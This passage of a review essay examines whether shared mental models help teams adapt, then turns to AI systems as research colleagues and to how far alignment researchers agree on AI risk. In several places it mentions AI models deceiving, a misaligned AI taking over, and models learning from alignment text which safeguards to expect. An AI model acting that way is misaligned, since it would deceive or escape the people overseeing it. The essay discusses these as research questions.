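The mixed crews did not do better on every measure. Cooke reports that 39 crews took part in the second session, which took place either 3 to 5 or 10 to 13 weeks after the first. Intact crews that returned after the shorter break were the only ones whose performance did not fall. Teamwork improved in the mixed crews but not in the intact ones, and members' knowledge did not change. Cooke takes these results as support for the theory that team cognition lies in interaction. They suggest that something other than knowledge improved the mixed crews' teamwork, unless the knowledge tests missed what members had learned about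 their new colleagues.

Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke link the mixed crews' success to the stability of their coordination. Coordination is stable if a small disturbance to the timing of members' communication dies away rather than grows. Each step multiplies the disturbance by e^λ, where λ (lambda) is a measure of stability. If λ is −0.04, the disturbance shrinks to 67 percent of its original size in ten steps, and if λ is 0.05, it grows to 165 percent. Mixed crews were more stable, and more stable crews overcame more roadblocks.

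More stable teams don't always perform better, though. In a later experiment that Cooke describes, crews with a computer model as their pilot were more stable than all-human crews but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with an expert human pilot performed best, even though they were no more stable than ordinary crews. Those missions were routine, so stability may matter more when something goes wrong.

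*Adaptive Team Performance* (Bedwell, 2019) seems to contradict the drone experiment. Sixty student teams in a simulated hospital waiting room sorted patients by how urgently they needed care. Halfway through, some teams lost a member, and others had a member replaced by someone from another team who already knew the task. The table shows how much each group's average sorting score improved from the first half to the second.

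| Team | First score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Three members throughout | 3.93 | 1.87 |
| Three members, one replaced | 4.60 | 0.13 |
| Two members throughout | 4.40 | 0.67 |
| Three members, one lost | 3.47 | 1.40 |

Intact trios improved more than trios with a replacement, but the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, or 0.09 on a two-tailed test). The trios with a replacement had also started with a higher score, and teams that started high tended to improve less, so the new member probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Teams that lost a member did not do detectably worse than teams that had two members all along.

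Shared models did not explain the intact trios' advantage. Across all 60 teams, the similarity of members' task models correlated at −0.03 with improvement. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.23, so Bedwell's data can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Teams also improved more when members judged each other's agreeableness accurately, and when they misjudged each other's openness to experience. Bedwell tested five personality traits and scored them in two ways, so some of these results may be due to chance.

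Changing a team's membership may reduce its routine performance somewhat but make it more flexible, which would reconcile the two experiments. In Bedwell's, the new colleague was the disruption, and the team then went on with much the same work. In the drone experiment, crews with new members also did worse at routine work after the break, but they did better when a roadblock appeared. Only the drone experiment tested flexibility, so that part of the explanation needs more evidence.

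### When the old strategy stops working

In *Building Team Adaptive Capacity*, Randall, Resick and DeChurch (2011) studied teams whose task changed. They had 74 three-person student teams try to increase the population of a city in the game SimCity, then abruptly moved them to a second city with the same goal. The first city was congested but surrounded by empty land, so the best strategies were to develop that land, build roads and add power plants. The second had little empty land, and the best strategies there were to allow denser building, cut property taxes and give city departments more money. The researchers had identified these strategies by trying nine options in each city.

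Many teams started the second city the same way they had started the first. Among the worst-performing third of teams, 48 percent began with the same two strategies in both cities, while no team in the top third did.

Teams with more similar or more accurate models of the new city's strategies adopted the right ones sooner. The standardized weights for predicting how soon were 0.23 for similarity and 0.26 for accuracy. But the correlation with the second city's final population was only −0.03 for similarity and 0.11 for accuracy.

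The benefit of a faster change was small. Changing sooner had a weight of 0.26 in predicting population, so a team one standard deviation higher in similarity could expect to gain 0.06 standard deviations of population (0.23 × 0.26) this way. That is about 260 residents in a city of 44,000. Neither this experiment nor Bedwell's supports a claim as strong as the one Randall and colleagues cite from Burke and colleagues (2006), that "adaptive team performance is not possible" unless members have similar models.

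The timing of the ratings limits what the experiment can show. Members rated the strategies after three of the four rounds in the second city, so changing strategy early may have made their models more similar, rather than similar models leading them to change early. The ratings also can't show whether teams that agreed strongly about the first city were slower to change in the second, which is what skeptics of shared models would most want to know. Success in the first city had almost no relation to success in the second (a correlation of −0.09), but that doesn't answer the skeptics' question, because a team's success doesn't show how closely its members agreed.

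The experiment gives clearer evidence about how a leader can help. Before starting on the second city, every team watched a video in which the mayor listed six strategies that other cities had used, including the three best for the second city. A randomly chosen half of the teams also heard the reasoning behind each strategy, such as that denser zoning had created more homes and jobs. These teams developed more similar and more accurate models, and they tended to change strategy sooner. The greater accuracy appeared to explain the faster change, but the same test for similarity was not significant.

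After a change, a team may agree closely because no one has updated their mental model to fit the new situation. Uitdewilligen and colleagues (2013), whose work Bedwell cites, found that teams performed better after a change when they updated their models more.

A single similarity score can't show whether a team has updated. Suppose the mental models of every pair in a team of three have a correlation of 0.9 before a change. One member then revises their model, which lowers their correlation with each of the others to 0.1, so the average falls to (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37. When a second member makes the same revision, one pair again agrees and two do not, so the average is still 0.37. It returns to 0.9 once the third member follows. The score is therefore the same after everyone has updated as it was before anyone had, and it is lowest while the team is updating.

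### The average effect on adaptation

*Team adaptation in context* (Christian, Christian and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of how teams perform when they have to adapt, found that mental models have one of the weakest relationships with success. The table shows the corrected correlations that Grote and Kozlowski report from the meta-analysis.

| Feature of the team | ρ with adaptive performance |
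|---|---|
| Actions specific to the change | 0.41 |
| Coordination | 0.30 |
| Transactive memory | 0.30 |
| Learning behavior | 0.27 |
| Forming plans | 0.24 |
| Communication | 0.22 |
| Mental models | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.13 means that a team in the top half on mental models has about a 54 percent chance of being in the top half on adaptive performance. For transactive memory, the chance is about 60 percent. The 0.13 is less than half the correlation of 0.30 that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found between similarity and performance in general. If shared models were especially valuable in new situations, one would expect their correlation with adaptive performance to be higher than their correlation with performance in general.

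This doesn't necessarily contradict the tank experiment. Marks and colleagues compared novel and routine environments within one experiment, whereas Christian and colleagues combined studies of changes as different as a new environment and downsizing. They argue that what helps a team adapt depends on whether the change comes from inside or outside the team and whether it is temporary or lasting. An average across all these changes could hide a strong benefit in some of them.

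Researchers also measure adaptation in different ways, and the choice of measure can change the result even within a single study. In the SimCity experiment, similarity had a simple correlation of 0.36 with the speed of strategy change but close to zero with final population. A meta-analysis could therefore find a moderate or negligible benefit depending on which measure it counted as adaptive performance.

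The higher correlation for transactive memory is plausible, since a team facing something unfamiliar needs to know which member might understand it. But part of that correlation may reflect coordination, which many measures of transactive memory include. Coordination correlates just as strongly with adaptive performance.

Similar-looking surprises can require different responses from a team. In another of Cooke's drone experiments, an experimenter posed as a software pilot and staged two kinds of failure, in which either a display stopped working or the "software" failed to understand its teammates. Crews overcame about two-thirds of each kind. With practice they got better at handling the broken displays but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings. Cooke suggests that crews solved display problems by coordinating, while their response to the pilot depended more on how much they trusted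 it.

### Problems without a clear goal

In almost all of this research, teams faced a new setting or a changed task. Replacing a team member counts as a new setting because the work stays the same, but losing one without a replacement counts as a changed task because the others have to divide that person's work.

| Study | What was new | Kind of novelty | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Battle environment | New setting | Mental models predicted performance more strongly than in routine settings |
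| *Training adaptive teams* | Situations during drone missions | New setting | Perturbation training did best in two of three tests |
| *Team coordination dynamics* | Roadblocks, and new colleagues for some crews | New setting | Mixed crews adapted better |
| Bedwell, replaced member | One colleague | New setting | Intact trios improved more; similarity did not explain it |
| Bedwell, lost member | Division of work | Changed task | No detectable harm |
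| Randall and colleagues | Which strategies worked | Changed task | Similar models went with faster change, but not with a larger population |
| Uitdewilligen and colleagues | A change during the work | Changed task | Teams that updated their models more did better |

All four experiments that measured or manipulated members' models in detail gave the teams their goals. The drone crews had targets to photograph, the hospital teams had patients to sort, and the city governments had a population to increase. The tank crew results are therefore not evidence that agreement helps when nobody is sure what the problem is.

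Most of the evidence that agreement does harm in such cases comes from other work, much of which also uses well-defined problems. Groups in hidden-profile experiments choose from a fixed list of options, one of which is best. The scientists in Zollman's simulations compare two treatments that are specified in advance. The business teams learned less when they agreed on an inaccurate model of their timing, but they still knew they were competing on share price.

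The start-ups that Blettner and West studied faced something closer to an unclear problem, since their leaders had to decide which opportunities were worth pursuing. The study's results favor partial agreement, but they are too tentative to settle the matter.

When a problem is new, a shared framing can hide part of it, but team members with no shared understanding may be unable to tell whether they disagree about what is happening or only about what to call it.

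To test these possibilities, researchers could give teams puzzling observations without saying what the problem was. They would measure members' mental models before and during the work, and have independent judges assess how each team defined the problem and tried to solve it. Scoring would be difficult because, with an unclear problem, the judges might disagree about what success was. Randall and colleagues could find the best strategies by trying them because everyone agreed that a larger population meant success.

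## Whether the findings apply to research teams

Most of the teams described so far found out quickly how well they were doing. A tank crew could see whether it had hit its target, and students running a city in SimCity could watch the population rise or fall. Much of the evidence comes from soldiers, medical crews and students like these, and research differs from their work in at least four ways.

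Feedback in research is slow and hard to interpret. An experiment can fail because the idea was wrong or because someone set it up badly. A research team's output is ideas, so it needs some variety in what its members propose as well as speed in carrying out those proposals. Projects within a group are often loosely connected, and two researchers may go for weeks without needing anything from each other. The group may also have no agreed right answer to compare its conclusions with.

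The three views lead to different expectations about research teams. If shared models help mainly by letting teams coordinate when there is no time to talk, they should help researchers less than tank crews, because researchers can usually stop and ask. If complementary knowledge matters more, transactive memory should be especially valuable in research. And if shared models narrow a team's thinking, they should do the most harm in teams whose job is to produce ideas.

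### Results by type of team

In their 2010 meta-analysis of team cognition, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus sorted teams into three types. Action teams, such as military crews, mainly coordinate physical acts. Decision-making teams, such as managers planning a budget, mainly combine information. Project teams do both, and they include research groups as well as engineering and product development teams.

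DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus predicted that shared or accurate models would matter most to performance in action teams and least in decision-making teams, but they found nearly the reverse.

| Type of team | Knowledge | ρ with performance | 90% confidence interval | Correlations | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Shared or accurate models | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 20 | 1,120 |
| Decision-making | Shared or accurate models | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.53 | 9 | 679 |
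| Project | Shared or accurate models | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.81 | 3 | 100 |
| Action | Complementary | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.59 | 10 | 617 |
| Decision-making | Complementary | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 6 | 343 |
| Project | Complementary | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.65 | 7 | 338 |

The figure of 0.52 for project teams is very weak evidence. It comes from three correlations and only 5 percent of the teams in the comparison, and some or all of those teams may have been engineers or consultants rather than researchers. The confidence intervals imply that if the true correlations were equal, a gap as large as the one between project and action teams would still appear about 13 percent of the time, and one as large as that between decision-making and action teams about 8 percent of the time. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, although the second is better supported.

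The way researchers measured performance could also explain the pattern. Across all types of team, shared or accurate models had a correlation of 0.26 with objective measures of performance and 0.42 with people's ratings of it. The gap between action and decision-making teams is almost exactly the same size. Good decisions are harder to count than destroyed targets, so studies of decision-making and project teams may have relied more on ratings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus did not separate the effect of team type from that of the performance measure.

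Even so, the results suggest that shared models also help teams that don't have to act quickly. The confidence intervals for decision-making and project teams are both well above zero. In decision-making teams, shared or accurate models had a correlation of only 0.15 with team process, compared with 0.33 in action teams. The models may therefore help decision-makers more by improving their judgment than by making teamwork smoother. If so, accuracy could account for much of the benefit, but these figures don't separate accuracy from similarity.

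The evidence for transactive memory in project teams is firmer. In these teams, transactive memory had a correlation of 0.54 with performance across seven studies and 0.77 with process, though the latter comes from only four studies. This fits the expectation that researchers benefit from knowing whom to ask. However, the overall correlation between complementary knowledge and performance was much lower in the 2017 update, so the performance figure for project teams may also be too high.

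### Features that research groups often have

Research groups often depend on outsiders for data, equipment or money. Many have a weak hierarchy, members from several backgrounds and colleagues in other cities. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Niler and colleagues tested whether such features change the link between team cognition and performance. The table gives ρ, with the number of correlations in parentheses, and covers transactive memory as well as shared models.

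| Feature | Teams with it | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy dependence on outsiders | 0.41 (17) | 0.32 (66) |
| No clear line of authority | 0.35 (74) | 0.28 (13) |
| Mix of gender, age or other social categories | 0.42 (8) | 0.32 (12) |
| Mix of professional backgrounds | 0.29 (19) | 0.36 (7) |
| Members work at different times | 0.22 (6) | 0.36 (70) |
| Members work in different places | 0.27 (3) | 0.35 (62) |

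Niler and colleagues expected team cognition to matter most when a team has little else to keep its members working together. A group of equals, for example, has no strong leader to follow, so it has to rely on what its members understand about the work and each other. The first three rows fit this explanation, but the evidence in them is weaker than it looks.

When the researchers allowed for differences in how studies had defined and measured team cognition, dependence on outsiders still seemed to matter, but the result was not statistically significant. Hierarchy no longer made a difference. There were too few studies of socially mixed teams to tell whether the mix mattered.

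In a further analysis, Niler and colleagues found that weak hierarchy strengthened the link only when studies had measured members' perceptions rather than the structure of their knowledge. However, the published figures for this result cover 4,294 teams with a clear hierarchy, while the main analysis has only 664, so the labels may be swapped. The paper therefore does not show that a flat research group has a special need for agreement.

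The result for professional backgrounds bears most directly on interdisciplinary research, where a group might include mathematicians, programmers and philosophers. Niler and colleagues found no reliable difference between mixed teams and teams with a single background in how much they gain from a common understanding. The average gain was slightly smaller for mixed teams, although one might expect it to be larger.

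The paper predicted that shared knowledge would matter more when colleagues could not meet, but it was less strongly linked to performance in dispersed teams than in others. This result held after adjustment for how studies had measured cognition. The paper's abstract is misleading on this point because it lists dispersion among the conditions in which cognition matters most and quotes figures from teams that were not dispersed.

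Niler and colleagues suggest that shared documents and message logs may partly replace the common knowledge that other teams rely on. Alternatively, teams that meet in person may do more urgent work, such as surgery. The figures for dispersed teams come from so few studies that a handful of new ones could change them.

The link was about as strong in teams that had worked together for a few hours (0.31) as in teams that had done so for years (0.30), which makes the laboratory evidence a little more relevant to research. The short life of most laboratory teams is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to applying the findings than the kind of work they do.

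### Software and design teams

Psychologists have studied slow work much less than fast work. In the dissertation *Measuring shared understanding of task-specific knowledge*, O'Connor noted that little was known about how shared understanding develops in slower-paced teams. The study followed four US Navy teams that worked on qualification standards. Four cases can show how members' knowledge changes during a task, but not whether teams with more shared understanding perform better.

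Software developers are a closer comparison with researchers, since they also divide intellectual work among specialists. *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams* (Levesque, Wilson and Wholey, 2001) reports that as members took on more distinct roles, they interacted less, and their models of the group's work and of each other's expertise became less alike. Levesque and colleagues had expected the models to become more similar over time.

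The same could easily happen in a research group. Once one member is the interpretability expert and another handles training, they have fewer reasons to talk, and each may be relying on an old idea of what the other does. Some of this loss may be harmless, since Lim's argument about divided tasks implies that specialists need little overlap where their work does not connect. But Levesque and colleagues also looked at members' models of each other's expertise, which transactive memory depends on. Specialization gives a team the different knowledge that transactive memory requires, but it may also make members less sure who knows what.

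Ryan's survey of 48 software teams in Ireland and the UK had compatible results. Teams acquired and shared tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words, through transactive memory and good social contact, and social contact mattered more. A group that wants to keep its specialists informed may therefore need to give them reasons to talk as well as a list of who knows what.

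Developers who work mostly online can still have similar mental models. In a preliminary study of Lucene, an open-source search library, Scozzi, Crowston and colleagues mapped the mental models of some of its developers. The core developers' models overlapped a lot but not completely, and some of the differences were related to how long they had been on the project. The study does not establish whether having similar models made the software better. People who see the project differently may also be less likely to become core developers, which could explain some of the similarity.

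The evidence on design work is even more limited. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* found that teams with similar mental models benefited more from good process in a simulated construction planning task. This task is closer to research than fighting a tank battle is, but it is much less open-ended than deciding what to study.

### Science teams

In *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies reviewed what is known about scientific teams. It found that research on these teams is limited and that much of the advice they receive comes from studies of teams in general. Funders rarely pay for research on science teams, and whole teams are hard to recruit. The committee notes that scientists are busy and may doubt the value of surveys and interviews.

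The committee still names shared mental models, transactive memory and cohesion as closely linked to achieving a team's objectives. It recommends that science teams develop a shared language when they form and pay attention to a shared mental model of the work when they plan a project. The advice is reasonable, but it rests largely on the same general research, so it doesn't independently confirm that the findings apply to scientists.

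The committee also describes features of science teams that could make shared understanding both more useful and harder to achieve. They often have to combine knowledge from very different fields, and members may join or leave as a project moves between phases. Large projects consist of several smaller teams whose goals may conflict. Although projects in some research groups are only loosely connected, many science teams depend heavily on close coordination.

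*Supporting effective collaboration in large transdisciplinary research teams* (Evidence & Policy Blog, 2025) describes interviews with members of TRUUD, a large British project on urban development and health. Members were committed to its aims and formed good relationships, but found it harder to develop a common understanding of how the team worked and what each person knew and expected. A research group's enthusiasm for its mission is therefore poor evidence that its members understand the work the same way. The interviews can't show how much this difficulty affected the quality of the research.

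Training does not reliably close such gaps. In a 2021 study by Morgan and colleagues, which the National Academies describe, interdisciplinary faculty teams attended a workshop over two half-days. Participants reported more trust and readiness to collaborate, but not more clarity about their team's roles, goals or processes. In a 2020 study by Gosselin and colleagues, doctoral students spent nine days learning how experts from other disciplines think. They became more aware of how their values about scientific knowledge differed from their teammates'. This awareness may be more useful to a research group than agreement, since people who know where they differ can work out whether the difference matters.

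A third study, by Hawk and colleagues (2024), followed early-career scholars who attended "innovation labs," workshops for developing new research ideas. Their productivity and attitudes to collaboration differed little, if at all, from those of scientists who took part in an institute's normal activities, but they were more likely to say they intended to submit grant proposals.

*Team Effectiveness Model for Science (TEMS)* makes a shared "mutual learning" mindset the central element of an effective science team. It proposes how teams should work but does not test whether teams that follow it do better research.

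Such a test would also need a good measure of research performance. According to the National Academies, evaluations of science teams tend to emphasize publications and neglect how the team functions. Publication counts are particularly poor at detecting the harm that skeptics of shared models worry about. An alignment team that agrees on the wrong threat model might publish many papers because its members spend little time debating what to study.

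### AI systems as research colleagues

Researchers increasingly work with AI systems as well as with each other. The National Academies call for more research on how these systems affect science teams. Recent evidence is mainly about what AI systems can produce, not whether people and AI systems understand the work in the same way.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot experiment. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a real gain on a research task, but the task had an unusually clear goal. Everyone could agree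 which script ran faster, so the experiment does not show how AI affects a group that has to decide which question to ask.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, has tested AI systems on less tidy work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards used for people. In October 2026, the leading systems averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent systems, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for an employee.

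Even very capable AI systems could narrow a team's thinking if they tended to give every member similar answers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. They gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

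These figures seem alarming partly because Jiang and colleagues compare them with random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of those pairs were answers to different requests, so they would differ even if the models were unoriginal. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a harder comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of those pairs still scored above about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models is therefore about what we would expect from answers with different ideas. But pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity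 remained.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time. About 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, while the rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither team collected answers from people, so we can't tell from this work whether human writers would have been more original. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind effect, but they do not claim to have disproved it.

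None of these studies tests whether the members of a research team start to think more alike when they rely on one AI system. It is reasonable to infer that they could, and that they might not notice.

Suppose three researchers each ask the same AI system why another AI misled its users, and 80 percent of the system's answers give poor output monitoring as the cause. There is a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that all three receive that explanation. One of them, who would otherwise have suggested the training reward, might drop the idea. The three would then arrive at their meeting in agreement and could easily mistake one system's usual answer for three independent judgments.

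The same system might widen the thinking of a team that already agrees. Suppose A and B worked without C. Without the system, both would probably blame output monitoring. If each asked the system once, there would be a 36 percent chance that at least one of them received a different explanation. So the effect on a team should depend on how varied its members' ideas were at the start and on whether they form their own views before they ask. Using several AI systems might help, but if Jiang and colleagues are even partly right, perhaps less than a team would expect.

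AI systems could also change what members know about each other. In the software teams that Levesque and colleagues studied, the mental models of members who interacted less became less similar. Researchers who ask an AI system instead of a colleague might similarly lose track of who knows what, even as their ideas about the problem converge. This too is an inference. To test both inferences, an experimenter could randomly assign research teams to work with one AI system, several or none, then count the distinct explanations each team considered and check whether its members could still name the right colleague to ask.

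## How far alignment researchers share a view of the risk

Testing whether AI systems are making alignment researchers think more alike requires first measuring how alike they think now. No published study appears to have measured this in an alignment team using paired ratings, concept maps or any of the other methods psychologists use. The best substitutes are one team's record of its members' opinions, and interviews and surveys across the field. These show which claims researchers accept, but not how each person connects them.

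### Eight members of one team

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published 43 arguments for expecting disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then recorded whether they agreed with each one, to clarify which arguments concerned them most and what these meant for their work.

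Victoria Krakovna, who ran the exercise, published the results that August as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The post belongs to a series, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), which also includes a literature review on threat models.

Members answered on a scale from "agree" to "disagree," with "unclear" in the middle, and added comments, which Krakovna published without names. The summary lists the arguments that drew the most agreement, disagreement and controversy.

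| Team's response | Number of arguments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over; training a system on a precise goal does not make it pursue that goal |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Preventing disaster requires a "pivotal act"; the world has no plan |
| Most controversial | 16 | The world can't just decide not to build AGI; building only weak AI systems won't solve the problem |
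| In none of these lists | 14 | People who rate AI outputs make systematic errors |

Members tended to reject the four arguments in the second row, so that row shows a shared view, as the first does. For example, they thought someone had to end the period of acute danger, but not that this required a pivotal act, which they understood as one decisive move by a small group. The team therefore largely shared a view of 13 arguments (30 percent) and was most divided over 16 (37 percent). Those 16 were spread across all six parts of the list, which range from global strategy to interpretability, and made up between 33 and 44 percent of the arguments in each part.

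The comments show some of these divisions. Of five comments on the claim that building only weak systems would be insufficient, two supported it and three opposed it. Three comments at least mostly supported the claim that researchers have no general way to give an AI system particular inner properties or to check that it has them. Two members mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability could provide a way.

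The team traced its disagreements to seven underlying questions, including whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly and whether systems will become useful for alignment research before they become capable of advanced deception. For a team choosing its research, a list like this is probably more useful than a similarity score, because it suggests what evidence might change people's minds.

However, the exercise is a weak substitute for measuring mental models. Members often agreed with an argument but not with what it implied about the danger. One accepted that AI would not stop at human ability but rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous. Krakovna concluded that it would have been better to rate each statement and its implications separately.

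Krakovna also sorted the answers to each argument from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't match one person's answers across arguments. Suppose four of the eight members agree with each of two arguments. The published totals would be the same whether the same four agree with both, which would suggest two camps, or the four who agree with the first all reject the second.

In a later review, Krakovna guessed that the overall pattern still held, perhaps with somewhat more disagreement with the arguments, but had not repeated the exercise. Krakovna had hoped other groups would try it but knew of none that had. The results describe only eight people in one company, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

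### What a joint strategy can hide

In 2025, 30 authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind and including Krakovna, published a plan for preventing AI from severely harming humanity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risk into four areas:

- Misuse: a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.
- Misalignment: a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
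- Mistakes: a system causes harm without realizing it.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It predicts that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, will make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily create.

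The plan is broader than Yudkowsky's list because it covers people who misuse AI, but narrower because it leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. It deals with systems that match or exceed the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Shah and colleagues also state several assumptions behind their choices, including that AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. In 2022, whether progress would be smooth was one of the seven questions behind the team's disagreements. By 2025 the plan depended on smooth progress, because the researchers intend to find their mistakes by testing each generation of systems before the next arrives.

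Members of the team did not all share the same view of the risk. In *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna told AI Impacts that misaligned power-seeking was the threat model most central to their thinking, and put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10 percent. Alex Turner, who also co-wrote the plan, was interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project that the research organization FAR.AI published in 2024. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but was mainly concerned that it would happen because a person had asked for it, which the plan classes as misuse. The plan covers both misalignment and misuse, so Krakovna and Turner could support it without settling their difference.

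Rohin Shah, the plan's lead author, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible, but that no argument was strong enough to make it the default expectation. Wiblin presents this as a disagreement with most people who work on AI safety. But Shah and Krakovna answered different questions, and their views are compatible, since someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction doesn't expect it by default either.

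### Interviews across the field

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer favored people who were senior or easy to reach, and sought a range of opinions and backgrounds. The main questions were what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one, which research would help most, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others.

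The field is more divided than an outsider might expect. The table shows how many people raised each view. People who didn't raise a view did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every subject came up in every interview.

| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble current language models | 7 | 4 |
| A misaligned AI could take over | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
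| Regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

When asked about mistakes, four people complained that many in the field do not think enough for themselves. Some thought researchers too readily adopted the views of a few leading figures, such as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Ole Jorgensen suspected there are "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring." Eight people considered the field too insular, for example because it had too little contact with universities or ignored the social sciences.

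These complaints are worth taking seriously because they come from insiders, but they don't measure how often researchers defer to each other. People notice deference more easily in others than in themselves, and two researchers who reach the same conclusion independently can look as if one copied the other.

The sample also skews the apparent level of disagreement in both directions. The interviewer sought out different opinions, which probably makes the field look more divided than it is. But everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was from MIRI or held similar views. The interviewer had approached some MIRI staff, but none were available. This left out an influential and unusually pessimistic group, which had little chance to reply to criticism from many of the interviewees.

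### What surveys add

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment or that existing research covered the full range of plausible approaches. Yet they were good at predicting how promising their community as a whole considered different lines of research.

Alignment researchers can know what their peers think and still doubt the field's approach, a little like team members who have an accurate team model but doubt the plan. Knowing their peers' views can help them see which approaches are unpopular and might deserve more work. But predicting the community's average opinion is easier than knowing which colleague holds which view.

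More recent evidence suggests that this knowledge has limits. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) polled a panel of 14 alignment researchers on a set of disputed questions in July 2026, then opened the polls to everyone. They write that many people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood on them. One possible reason is that papers and job advertisements show which research is popular, while opinions on disputed claims are harder to see.

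*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a larger survey of 111 AI experts. It found two main clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many did not know specific safety concepts, so part of the division may reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments. Because the survey covers AI experts in general, it can't show what safety researchers believe.

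People can also agree on precautions without agreeing on the danger. *New Survey*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, asked 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI companies should do. The 51 who replied broadly agreed on many of the practices. Someone who fears misuse and someone who fears deception could both support testing a system before its release, although they would probably want different tests.

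### Too uniform or too divided

Researchers who think the field is too uniform worry about how people enter it. If newcomers have to accept the same few books and essays before anyone will discuss AI risk with them, they are likely to make the same mistakes. Their agreement would also be weaker evidence than it seems, as the later announcements are in Zollman's marble example.

The DeepMind exercise is partial evidence against this view. All eight members had read Yudkowsky's list, and they still disagreed about more than a third of it. But because they were answering Yudkowsky's questions, their answers could not show whether they had all overlooked a danger missing from the list.

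Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that people sometimes describe alignment research as lacking established theories, methods and concepts. The interviews fit this description, since researchers disagreed about what kind of AI to expect and what to do about it. A young field could reasonably be in this state, and disagreement does less harm if people can say exactly what they disagree about, as the DeepMind team did.

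Both views could be right, because a divided field can consist of uniform teams. Suppose 20 researchers favor one threat model and 20 favor another, and they form ten teams of four. Every team could be unanimous if people join colleagues who agree with them, or split two against two if they mix evenly. A survey of all 40 would give the same result either way. Holly Elmore, one of FAR.AI's interviewees, suspected that part of the community was deliberately insular because its members wanted to work with like-minded people. If that is common, teams could be much more uniform than the field as a whole, but nobody has measured enough teams to know.

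Uniform opinion matters more because it isn't reliably correct. Shah gave Wiblin an example of how quickly it can change. Two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of including more alignment research in the text that AI models learn from, so that the models could help with that research. Opinion is now nearly the opposite. Researchers worry that a model could learn from such text to behave like a malicious AI, or learn which safeguards to expect. A team that had committed itself to the earlier view would now have to undo its work.

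### Safeguards that fail together

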